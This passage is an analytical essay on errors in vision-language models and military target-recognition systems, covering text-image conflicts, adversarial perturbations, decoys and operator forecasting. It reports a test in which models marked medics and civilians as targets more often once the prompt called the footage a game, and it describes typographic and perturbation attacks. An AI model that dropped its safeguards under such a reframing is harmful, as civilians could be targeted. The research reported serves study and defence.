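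Models differ in whether they rely more on text or images when the two conflict. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that many models had a "blind faith in text", with Claude Haiku's preference for the text reaching 87% in one condition. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found that some older models described the picture even when the prompt asked them to report the caption. Barua and colleagues think much of the apparent faith in text arises because the passages were stronger evidence than the images. A grainy thermal image paired with a clear, confidently worded intelligence report would create the same imbalance.

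### Answering from memory

False context can also come from a model's own training, even when nothing in the prompt is misleading. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things. They added a fifth leg to a puma and a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags, chessboards and other well-known patterns. They then asked five leading models of the time, in neutral wording, to count the legs, stripes or pieces.

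All five models scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. They averaged 17.05% on the altered ones, and 2.12% on those showing an animal with an extra leg. About 76% of all answers on the altered pictures would have been right for the normal version of the subject, such as four legs for a puma. When asked only whether the picture showed an animal with four legs, or the equivalent for other subjects, the models were right 25% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the models weren't guessing but usually giving the familiar answer.

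Removing the background raised counting accuracy from 17% to 38% and more than halved the share of familiar answers, so the background apparently helped trigger the expectation. Telling models to double-check their answers or to rely only on the image made little difference. Letting them reason for longer raised accuracy to about 40%, but accuracy fell when they reasoned beyond that point.

This error seems to have a similar cause to people's mistakes with the trick playing cards, but those viewers saw each card for only a fraction of a second and usually got it right with a slightly longer look. The models had the whole picture and no such time limit. Vo and colleagues also tested people under time pressure, who scored between about 45% and 96%. So some people make these mistakes when rushed, though far less often than the models, and few would keep insisting on four legs after a second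 look.

People and models differ more sharply on the study's optical illusions. In one famous illusion, two equal circles appear to be different sizes because of the circles around them. Vo and colleagues made versions in which the two circles really did differ. Models often still gave the well-known answer to the original, that the circles are equal, and they were right on only 24% of the altered illusions. People usually get illusions wrong because they trust their eyes too much, but the models relied too little on the image, probably because they had learned that answer from text.

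Expectation can also make a model miss an object that doesn't belong in a scene. *ORIC* (2025), a test built from objects in unlikely places, includes an office scene in which GPT-5 identified the computer mouse but failed to recognise a train. Palmer's volunteers also had trouble recognising a mailbox in a kitchen, although they saw it only briefly.

None of this work tested military vehicles, but armies often alter familiar objects. Crews in Ukraine have welded so much sheet metal onto some tanks that they look like sheds. A model that relies on what a tank normally looks like could miss one, and so could a soldier who had never seen one. The soldier would probably need only one explanation, but Vo and colleagues found that showing models examples of five-legged animals didn't help. They found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok 4, both released in 2025, though the newest models may do better.

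### Words inside the scene

Misleading text can be on the object as well as in the prompt. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI demonstrated such a "typographic attack" by sticking a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple. Their CLIP model classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, assembled 1,162 real photographs of hundreds of kinds of object with misleading words beside them. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports that the words reduced accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 models. Westerhoff and colleagues found that models with larger language components were less vulnerable and better at understanding the written words. This suggests that the remedy is for models to interpret the words correctly rather than ignore them.

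People also rely on labels, usually with good reason. A soldier who sees "FLOUR" on a closed sack can reasonably believe it, and smugglers exploit that trust, but he would not believe the same word painted on a howitzer. Whether a typographic error is humanlike therefore depends on whether the object is in plain view. CLIP was misled by a word that anyone could read, but its mistake was alien because a person looking at an apple labelled "iPod" can see enough to reject the label.

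This makes typographic attacks easier to explain than faint perturbations, because an investigator can see the word and cover it up. They are also much easier for an enemy to carry out, because they require paint rather than a copy of the model. But the text may not look suspicious. *Not What You Asked For* describes an earlier method, SceneTAP, that used a language model to plan misleading words that suited the scene and choose where to put them. Its signs fooled leading models in physical settings while looking natural to people.

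### A decade of disappearing errors

Vision-language models now make few obvious errors on ordinary scenes. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared nine systems from 2017 to 2025 on 100 everyday photographs and 100 film frames showing complicated social behaviour. One frame shows a nurse vaccinating a yelping boy. The 2017 system described "a young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", while a 2024 model described the injection and the boy's reaction.

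For each image, 20 people wrote a description and 50 others voted for the best. Murlidaran and Eckstein measured how close each model's description was in meaning to the winning one. On the film frames, the four older models' descriptions scored below the lowest-ranked human ones. Those of the five newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, scored close to the highest-ranked human ones. The newer models did about as well on 100 further images that had never been online, so they can't simply have memorised the films.

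The newer models had almost stopped missing, misnaming or inventing relevant objects, or leaving them out of their descriptions. They still made what Murlidaran and Eckstein call spatial dependence errors, which occur when a model and people rely on different parts of the image. To detect these errors, the researchers covered a third of the image at a time and compared how much covering each part changed people's and models' descriptions. A model could therefore describe a scene correctly and still count as making this error, because the test measures which parts of the image its description depends on.

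That last result is tentative because each comparison uses only three covered regions, and a correlation between three pairs of numbers is very unstable. On the everyday photographs, the rate of these errors barely changed between the 2017 system and the newest models, so part of that rate might be noise in the measure.

Models that describe a vaccination well can't count a puma's legs because they rely heavily on expectation. Expectations are usually correct in photographs and films. Pumas have four legs, and someone holding a syringe near a child's arm is probably giving an injection. Vo and colleagues chose pictures in which the expectation was false, so a model that relies on it will do badly on their test, as will a person, to a lesser degree. Xu and colleagues ranked vision-language models closest to people, but they used distorted pictures without false context, so their ranking doesn't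 settle how alike models and people are when someone is trying to deceive them.

### Soldiers, medics and a video game

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published by the evaluation firm Vals AI on 17 November, tested current models in conditions closer to war. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI built a three-dimensional model of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, armoured vehicles and soldiers, but also civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They saved frames from almost 200 camera positions on imaginary attack, bomber and observation drones. An image model then added terrain, video interference and on-screen displays to make the frames look like real footage, as Antipov (2026) explains in *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов. Достаточно назвать войну игрой*.

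Vals AI asked 14 models to draw boxes around military targets. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers. Antipov adds medics, and NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026) adds journalists.

The researchers also ran the task with a prompt that described the images as coming from a computer game. The share of answers that marked at least one target changed as follows, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) and, for Sonnet, Wilkins's *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (2026).

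| Model | Described as real | Described as a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 75% |

These figures count any marked target, so an answer that correctly boxes a tank counts the same as one that boxes a medic. They don't show that false context changed what the models saw, as it did for the people watching the white Corolla. GPT-6 Astra's rate probably rose because it stopped refusing. Vals AI says it didn't specifically evaluate targeting accuracy.

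A model that draws a box around a medic may have mistaken the medic for a combatant, or it may have recognised the medic and drawn the box anyway because the prompt asked for targets. Only the first is an error of perception. In another part of the test, models reported whether people were visible below a drone, and then received images of the simulated strikes that followed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted in its reasoning that one image seemed to show casualties, added "that's fine, just report", and reported a person below. It had read the image correctly but misjudged what to do with it.

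Militarnyi published a comparison of all 14 models on a single generated image of wounded people and medical staff, once with the realistic description and once with the game. One image can prove that a model is capable of marking a medic. If researchers repeat each prompt many times on that image, it can also show that the description alone changes the answer. It can't show how often this happens elsewhere or which model is safest. If all 14 models were equally good and each independently marked a medic in one image out of ten, there would still be a 77% chance that at least one did so on any given image, and it would look worse than the rest by luck. The nearly 200 camera views are much better evidence, though they all come from one invented battlefield.

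Vals AI also used real satellite images of Minab, taken in 2024 and 2025, before the American strike on the school. Antipov reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials under a realistic description and in 23 of 32 when the prompt described a game. Three OpenAI models never marked it under the realistic description but marked it in 28% to 41% of trials under the game description, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). Those models may have refused the realistic task, in which case we can't tell from their zeros how they interpreted the building.

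Published accounts trace the real strike to an outdated record. But a model that received recent images still often marked the school, so an AI check wouldn't necessarily have caught the mistake. A hurried analyst might have given the same answer, because the building stood next to a base and the prompt asked for military targets. To test this, researchers would have to give trained analysts the same images and instructions. They could also test the effect of false context, for example by telling analysts and models that enemy fighters were disguised as medics and counting how many more medics each marked.

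### Still open to faint changes

Faint perturbations still fool vision-language models, at least when the attacker uses a good method, so these models have not simply exchanged the old weaknesses for human ones. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) shows successful attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude 4.0 without access to their internal workings. The attacks changed brightness by up to 16 of 256 levels, and participants recognised only about 32% of the altered images as altered. OpenAI's o3 sometimes zoomed in on the centre of an image and flagged it as uncertain, but its final answer stayed close to what the attacker wanted.

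Later models have the same problem. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), researchers submitted altered pictures to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary web pages. All three described a panda as a dog, and a pizza in terms of elephants and their natural surroundings. These are selected examples, so they show that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

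An attack's success depends heavily on the method. In *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025), faint changes made with a simpler technique disrupted the models used to compute them, but commercial models still described the image accurately. Only much stronger, visible changes made GPT-5.1 and several others describe things that weren't there. An enemy therefore needs more skill to fool a large commercial model than to fool an ordinary classifier, but the protection is far from complete.

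These models can make both humanlike and alien errors, and a written answer can hide which kind has occurred. When a classifier labels a pizza "elephant", anyone looking at the picture can see that the answer is absurd. A vision-language model misled by a pattern that nobody can see may produce a fluent, humanlike description of elephants in their habitat, and an officer who reads the report without opening the image has no reason to doubt it.

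### What runs on the weapon

Large models haven't replaced older recognition software in war. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) describes language models as a late addition to American targeting. The Pentagon has used machine vision for targeting since 2021, including to identify targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Language models helped identify and rank targets in Iran. They do this work at headquarters, where computers are large and an answer can take a few seconds.

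A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 83 metres in three seconds, so a model that takes that long to answer describes a scene the drone has already left. Vals AI considered general-purpose models impractical for live targeting because of such delays and the limits of onboard computers, EconoTimes reports. The US Congressional Research Service has found that the Pentagon doesn't yet use the most advanced models directly in autonomous weapons, according to 24 Канал's *Это доступно каждому* (2026).

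Some weapons carry their own recognition software. Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly includes AI-based targeting (*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, 2026). Manufacturers rarely publish what kind of network they use, but limits on speed and power make a small, specialised one much more likely than a model that can discuss the scene. The shortcuts and perturbations that mislead plain classifiers are therefore still a problem.

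The two types of system may also share errors. Vals AI's larger worry is that people could use general models to label huge amounts of battlefield footage and then train small targeting networks on those labels. If the general model tends to label any man beside a trench as a soldier, the small network will learn that label as correct. It could then repeat a mistake that began with a humanlike expectation and add shortcuts of its own, and the drone would carry no prompt or written reasoning to show where the mistake came from.

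## How have target-recognition systems failed in trials and in war?

Armed forces rarely publish accuracy figures for target-recognition software, so the standard examples are two failures in American trials, both several years old. Newer evidence comes mainly from the war in Ukraine, where each side tries to deceive the other's drones. That evidence often shows what soldiers tried, but not whether it worked.

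### Two old trials

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor viewing several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident in its answers.

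An operator who trusted that confidence would have expected about 10 mistakes in 100 answers but gotten about 75. Simpson found this more worrying than the low accuracy, and put the blame on the people who had chosen the training data, not on the algorithm.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change lowered accuracy. The angle may have been the cause, since large changes in viewing angle alone sharply reduced accuracy in Shaya's radar experiments. The 25% accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing what answers the program could give. Random guessing would average 25% with four types of missile, but only 2.5% with 40.

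This error is partly humanlike and partly alien. A new angle makes recognition harder for people too. Nobody has tested analysts on the same images, but an analyst who had only ever seen a missile from the side would probably notice that the overhead view was unfamiliar and become less sure. The program's confidence did not reflect the unfamiliar angle.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the other trial as part of Squad X, a program to help small infantry units sense who is approaching them. Scharre recounts it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, drawing on an interview with Phil Root of DARPA. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system so that it could learn to recognise people. On the seventh day they tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected.

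All eight Marines got past the AI security camera undetected, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled audibly the whole way, and another walked up behind a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise people by how they look when walking, which worked for six days but failed when the Marines moved differently or hid their bodies.

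A system that detected 31% of such approaches would miss eight in a row about 5% of the time, so eight undetected approaches out of eight are not conclusive. There were also fewer than eight independent attempts, because some Marines used the same trick.

The somersaults caused an alien error, since a sentry might wonder what the Marines were doing but would have no doubt that they were people. The box and the tree are mixed cases. People ignore a box that sits still, and soldiers have long hidden behind branches because it works on other soldiers. But any sentry would notice a box crossing a field, so these disguises might fool a person who glanced once but not one who watched the Marines approach.

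Scharre told Task & Purpose that the trial didn't reflect what AI could do even in 2023. A current vision-language model could probably describe a somersaulting Marine easily, but a small network on a battery-powered sensor might not recognise one.

### Newer exercises

In 2025 the US Army's 4th Infantry Division tested target-recognition models in the Ivy Sting 2 exercise. According to ExecutiveGov, soldiers spent a week training the models to label old vehicles on a firing range as tanks. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, told reporters that the system did well on single targets and that later tests would involve several at once.

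Without figures, "well" is hard to compare with Simpson's 25%. The test also seems to have been easy, because the system was looking for the same kind of wrecks it had just trained on, in the same place. The planned move from one target to several is harder, and it was one of the changes in the Air Force test.

Exercises like this can also reward answers that would be wrong in battle. Armies don't want to destroy working tanks for practice, so they train software to treat wrecks as tanks. In late 2020, soldiers and Marines in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise used an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Finding it counted as a success, but in war an enemy could use the same inflatable tank as a decoy, and identifying it as a real tank would be an error.

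A better-documented Air Force trial from the summer of 2025, DASH-2, tested a later step, in which AI matched weapons to targets that someone had already identified. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human teams took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the ten weren't usable. Major General Robert Claude gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A hurried planner could also forget the weather, so the error is humanlike, but it isn't an error in recognising objects.

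### Decoys that would fool anyone

Two recent disasters linked to AI are weak evidence about how recognition fails. Officials trace the strike on the school in Minab to an outdated record, and The Insider reports that a Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 failed to get around a building. Deliberate deception is more informative, because the deceiver has to guess what the other side's people and machines rely on.

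Inflatable decoys fool both people and machine classifiers. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) describes Russian import records for "aircraft", "tanks" and "rocket launchers" worth about €110 million, listed under a customs code for goods made of plastic sheeting. Most came from China. The newest decoys imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and can deceive radar. The records are good evidence that Russia is buying decoys in large numbers, but they don't show how often Ukrainian drones attack them.

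When a decoy works, the error is humanlike. If the decoy's shape, heat and radio signals all match a tank's, a competent analyst with the same evidence would also report a tank. Watching for longer may expose a decoy, because one that stays put for days while the vehicles around it come and go looks suspicious. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that a convincing decoy has to imitate a real unit's routine as well as its appearance.

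Russia's foam Gerbera and wooden Parodiya decoy drones carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that reflects radar waves back towards their source and makes a small object look larger. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, writes that with the lens, they look enough like armed Shahed drones for defenders to treat them as threats. According to media reports, decoys have made up half of some attacks. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

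When a radar operator, or a program reading the same signal, can't tell a decoy from an armed drone, bad reasoning isn't the cause. Firing may even be the right decision. If half the incoming drones are armed, a defender who ignores an unidentified one has a 50% chance of letting a warhead through. Decoys do their damage by making the defender spend money shooting at them, which is why Ukraine now also uses interceptor drones that cost about $2,500.

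Maurin, who fought in Ukraine, describes one deception whose effect was directly observed. In January 2025, Maurin's unit didn't know whether Russian troops had taken a trench near Pokrovsk. Maurin knew the Russians were listening and radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to search the trench. Like the crew of the Vincennes, the soldiers made the humanlike error of acting on false context.

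Maurin wants armies to use the same approach against the software that sorts targets, feeding it false signatures until it gives wrong answers or wastes analysts' time. But Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". This caution is more credible because Maurin runs a company that develops decoys and has a commercial reason to be optimistic. A decoy might work only the first few times, because engineers can add confirmed fakes to the training data.

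Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) also describes decoys without showing whether they worked. Photographs and videos from November 2026 show mannequins in military gear at roadside positions in occupied territory, posed as teams that shoot down drones. Analysts at Exilenova+, the Telegram channel that published the footage, thought the mannequins were probably meant for drones that find and attack targets by themselves. That is a guess about Russian intentions, and Militarnyi does not report that any drone attacked a mannequin.

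A drone that mistook a mannequin for a soldier after a brief look from a distance would be making a humanlike error. The error would start to look alien if the drone had circled for ten minutes and the mannequin had never moved.

Some decoys clearly target human habits. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, from December 2026, describes dummy weapons placed in plain view near real ones that are much better hidden. An operator who finds the dummy may stop searching. A program that scans every part of the image equally wouldn't stop at the dummy, but it might still report it and miss the hidden weapon.

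Claims about successful decoys can be false. In March 2026, a picture spread online that seemed to show a bomb crater among aircraft painted on an Iranian runway, supposedly proving that American forces had bombed a drawing. Manojlović (2026) reports in *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* that the picture contained the invisible watermark of a Google image generator. That same week, a real Israeli video of a strike on an Iranian helicopter led to speculation that the target was a decoy, but no official has confirmed that it was.

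### Tyres on bombers

Satellite images show that, since 2023, Russian crews have covered the wings of bombers and other aircraft with old tyres. The purpose was unclear at first, and some observers thought the tyres might protect against small drones.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to confuse weapons that compare the view from an onboard camera with stored images of the target. Ukraine had recently received cruise missiles that do this with infrared cameras. The tyres change the aircraft's outline and heat pattern, so the missile may no longer find a close enough match to lock on.

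The article treats a comment by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation. Moore said that "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The comment is useful evidence that the trick can work on some models, but Moore was giving an example in a talk about training data, not describing a missile that had missed. An American official also can't settle what Russian commanders intended.

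In June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones launched from containers inside Russia. Video from Ukraine's security service shows drones reaching aircraft with tyres on their wings, according to The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025). In two clips, drones land on the radar domes of two A-50 surveillance planes, one covered in tyres and the other in what look like sandbags.

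So the tyres didn't save those aircraft, but this is a poor test of whether tyres confuse machines. People were flying the drones at least part of the time. The security service said AI took over when a drone lost its connection, according to Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation*. Viewers can't tell from a short clip who or what chose the final target. The service also selected the clips, and had little reason to include a drone that flew past a bomber without recognising it. The tyres were probably meant to stop cruise missiles, not drones.

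If the tyres ever do hide a bomber from a machine, the error is alien, because a person looking at the same picture sees a bomber with tyres on it. Russia has also painted the outlines of bombers on the ground at the Engels air base, probably to attract missiles to empty concrete. An outline could fool a person who had only one coarse image from directly above, so a machine that mistook it for a bomber would be making a more humanlike error. With a sharper image or a lower angle, the person would notice that the outline was flat.

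### Stripes on trucks

In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian army trucks with bold white patterns over their dark green paint. This is the clearest recent attempt to cause alien errors. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls, both covering even the wheels. In the First World War, the British navy painted ships in similar patterns to make it harder for submarine crews to judge their course and speed.

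The intention is better documented this time. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) reports that a Russian military blogger described the stripes as an attempt to confuse drones' guidance systems. Ukraine had begun sending drones such as the American-made Hornet to attack supply trucks far behind the front. A source told Janes that most Hornet strikes had used AI guidance and targeting.

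Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes trucks look unlike the images the classifier trained on. Any person can still recognise the trucks, but engineers would need thousands of pictures of painted ones to retrain the software, and by then the Russians could have changed the pattern. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy also expected the paint to have an effect, partly because armies don't want these systems to generalise so freely that one trained on military buses attacks school buses.

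These are informed predictions, not measurements. In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer in Ukraine's Azov Corps said that Russia had no effective way to protect its supplies. The officer was talking about all Russian countermeasures, including nets and men with shotguns every 50 metres along important roads, and had an obvious interest in saying that none worked. The remark came in June, soon after the first photographs, so it is weak evidence of how well later patterns worked.

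The stripes can still protect trucks when a person decides whether to attack. The officer said that the drones can find and attack targets without an operator, but that Azov's policy is for a person to make the decision. Suppose the software flags 90% of plain trucks and 50% of striped ones, and the operator examines only the trucks it flags. The operator would never see half of the striped trucks, even if they correctly recognised every truck they examined.

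Missed targets like these are also harder to document than successful decoys. When a drone attacks an inflatable tank, the deceiver gets video and torn plastic and is happy to publish the evidence, but there is nothing to film when a drone ignores a striped truck. Ukraine could compare how often its software flags plain and striped trucks, but publishing the result would help Russia choose its next pattern. Alien errors may therefore be more common in this war than the public evidence suggests, but the lack of evidence is no reason to assume that they are.

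However, Newdick points out that the stripes make a truck much more conspicuous to people, and engineers could train drones to look for them, since no civilian vehicle on those roads looks like that. After such an update, the stripes that had hidden a truck from the software could make it the easiest target.

### From pixels to paint

All of these deceptions, including the tyres and stripes, are easy for people to see. No published account confirms that either side has used an imperceptible perturbation, a faint, calculated pattern, in battle. Such use would be hard to confirm, because the attacker might never learn why it lost a target and the defender would keep the pattern secret. But there are also good reasons to expect armies to choose paint that people can see.

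An attacker who paints a truck to fool a classifier has less control than one who attacks digitally and sets the exact value of every pixel the classifier receives. The painter controls only the paint, while the pixels also depend on the camera, the weather and the drone's route.

Distance removes fine detail. The Hornet's cameras pick up targets at 300 to 500 metres on average, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. Suppose its picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees, which are invented but ordinary figures for a camera. An eight-metre truck seen from the side would then look like this:

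| Distance | Length of the truck | Stripe 50 cm wide | Detail 5 cm wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 133 pixels | 8 pixels | 0.8 pixels |
| 300 m | 44 pixels | 3 pixels | 0.3 pixels |
| 500 m | 27 pixels | 2 pixels | 0.2 pixels |

At 300 metres, the camera averages any five-centimetre detail with its surroundings, so a finely printed pattern appears plain grey. Wide stripes still show up in the image, but people can see them too.

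When the drone moves, its viewing angle changes, and the pattern can land on the wrong pixels. The changes then act like random ones, which had only a hundredth of the effect in the earlier example of a simple classifier for tanks and trucks. Real networks tolerate small shifts better than that classifier does, so a real attack would keep more of its effect, but it would still weaken.

Shadows can also disrupt the attacker's pattern. A faint perturbation might change brightness by eight of 256 levels, while a shadow across the side of a truck can change it by far more. Mud, faded paint and compression of the drone's video alter the pattern further, and a printer or paint shop can't reproduce every colour the attacker calculated.

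Researchers can overcome much of this by designing a pattern for many views at once. The MIT team that made a classifier see a rifle in a turtle did so in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Instead of attacking one picture, they looked for a pattern p that maximised the average result over many simulated views v:

average over v of log P(rifle | pattern p seen in view v)

The views differed in angle, distance, lighting and background. The team then 3D-printed the turtle and photographed it 100 times. The classifier called it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and fooled a classifier in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car.

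Physical attacks are therefore possible, but a pattern usually needs bigger changes to work from many views than to work on a single picture. The swirls on the turtle's shell and the stickers were easy to see. Both teams also knew which classifier they were attacking. Russian engineers would need a copy of the Hornet's software, perhaps from a crashed drone, or a similar enough substitute. The zebra stripes might work without either, because by Humphreys's explanation they only have to look unlike the training images.

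A second sensor makes it harder still to disguise a truck. Newdick notes that paint that confuses an ordinary camera may have little effect on a thermal one, especially at longer infrared wavelengths. According to RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the effect of the stripes depends partly on how drones combine the two kinds of camera, and on whether the trucks also carry thermal camouflage. If a drone flags a truck when either camera recognises it, the disguise has to fool both at once. A pattern that defeats the ordinary camera 80% of the time and the thermal camera 10% of the time would then hide the truck only 8% of the time, if the two fail independently.

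## Can operators anticipate a machine's errors?

The Russian crews who painted stripes on their trucks were guessing when a drone's classifier would fail. The drone's operator has to guess the same thing, and may have only seconds to do it.

An operator could try to predict how often a classifier will be wrong, which images it will get wrong, and what the wrong labels will be. Suppose it mislabels 100 of 1,000 vehicles. An operator who correctly predicted the number of errors still wouldn't know which labels to check. One who also predicted which images it would mislabel, but not what the wrong labels would be, would know where to look but not whether the danger was overlooking a tank or firing on a bus.

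These forecasts help with different decisions. The law expects a commander to judge a weapon's likely effects before using it, and for that the failure rate matters most. An operator watching a screen needs to know which labels to doubt. Most experiments test only one kind of forecast, which is a large part of why their results seem to conflict.

### How often will it fail?

Operators can't anticipate a machine's errors from its displayed confidence alone, as the overconfident Air Force program showed. If they ignore that confidence, they need another basis for estimating how likely the machine is to be wrong, and people tend to start out too optimistic about AI.

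Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Those who got no feedback expected another person to beat them by 0.8 questions on average, and an AI to beat them by 3.0. They also thought the AI's performance would vary less from topic to topic than a person's.

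Other participants saw the real scores after every set. They adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. The researchers had picked AI systems about as accurate as the people, but after 16 sets participants still rated the better AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally good humans. Feedback therefore removed most of the bias, but a drone operator may never learn whether the machine labeled a distant target correctly.

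People also misjudge where a system's ability ends. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people judge where else a language model will succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. People generalised in consistent ways, but their expectations didn't match how the models performed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. An officer who has watched a classifier find a camouflaged tank might similarly trust it too readily to identify an ordinary truck on unfamiliar ground.

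*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes mathematically how a system can have weak spots that users can't see at first. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time over fields and 25% of the time over snow, and nine-tenths of the test images show fields. It averages 88% on the test, which greatly overstates how accurate it will be for a unit that deploys to snowy ground in January.

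### What will the wrong answer be?

The most encouraging evidence that people can anticipate a classifier's errors comes from Zhou and Firestone (2019), *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They used 48 patterns that another research team had generated to fool a classifier. The patterns look like abstract designs, but the classifier confidently gave them labels such as "pinwheel" and "bagel". Zhou and Firestone told about 200 people that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers to pictures, and asked them to guess which of two labels it had given each pattern. The other label came from a different pattern in the set. People picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

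Zhou and Firestone varied the task in further experiments. People could usually tell the machine's first choice from its second, such as "bagel" from "pretzel" for a round golden blob. Even with all 48 labels on the screen at once, 88% of people did better than chance. The results were similar for coloured static, altered digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify images.

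A year later, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They calculated how often people's answers matched the machine's, instead of counting the people who did better than chance. This table compares the two measures.

| What people had to choose | People who beat chance | Answers that matched the machine's | Expected from guessing |
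|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| One of 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| One of 8 pictures of static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| One of 9 digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Label for a photograph with a noisy patch, out of 2 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Label for a textured object, out of 2 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The row for 48 labels shows how the same answers can support opposite conclusions. Someone who guesses at random on 48 pictures, with 48 labels to choose from for each, will match the machine about once, so two matches beat chance. If 100 people each matched the machine on five pictures and missed on the other 43, one researcher could report that 100% of people can anticipate the machine, because all of them beat chance, and another could report that people get the machine's answer wrong 90% of the time.

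The share of people who beat chance is also easy to inflate. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, plus half of those with exactly one. If people guessed at random, 26% would get two or more matches and 37% would get exactly one, so this method would count about 45% of them (26% + 18.5%) as beating chance. The actual figure was 88%, so people did have some insight. But none of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels, in two versions of the experiment, matched the machine on even half of the pictures.

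Both measures are legitimate. The finding that nearly everyone does better than chance matters to a psychologist who wants to know whether people and classifiers have anything in common. But an operator needs to predict which wrong answer a classifier will give, so he or she should look at the average, and 10% is far too low to rely on.

Dujmović and colleagues also examined what people's success depended on. A few of the patterns, including one of a chain-link fence, look like the object the classifier named. Others share a colour or a curve with it, which is enough to rule out most of the alternatives. One pattern that the classifier labelled "volcano" contains a glowing orange curve, so people could guess well when they were offered "volcano" and three random labels. The curve no longer helped when the researchers changed the alternatives to "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across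 ten such pictures, agreement with the classifier fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with alternatives chosen this way, where guessing would give 25%. The classifier had been more than 99% confident when choosing from 1,000 labels.

How well people match static to a machine's labels depends on which pictures they see. Zhou and Firestone found that people improved with practice, which suggests that training might help operators. But when Dujmović and colleagues generated new static with a different method, people performed at chance overall and did no better on any single picture.

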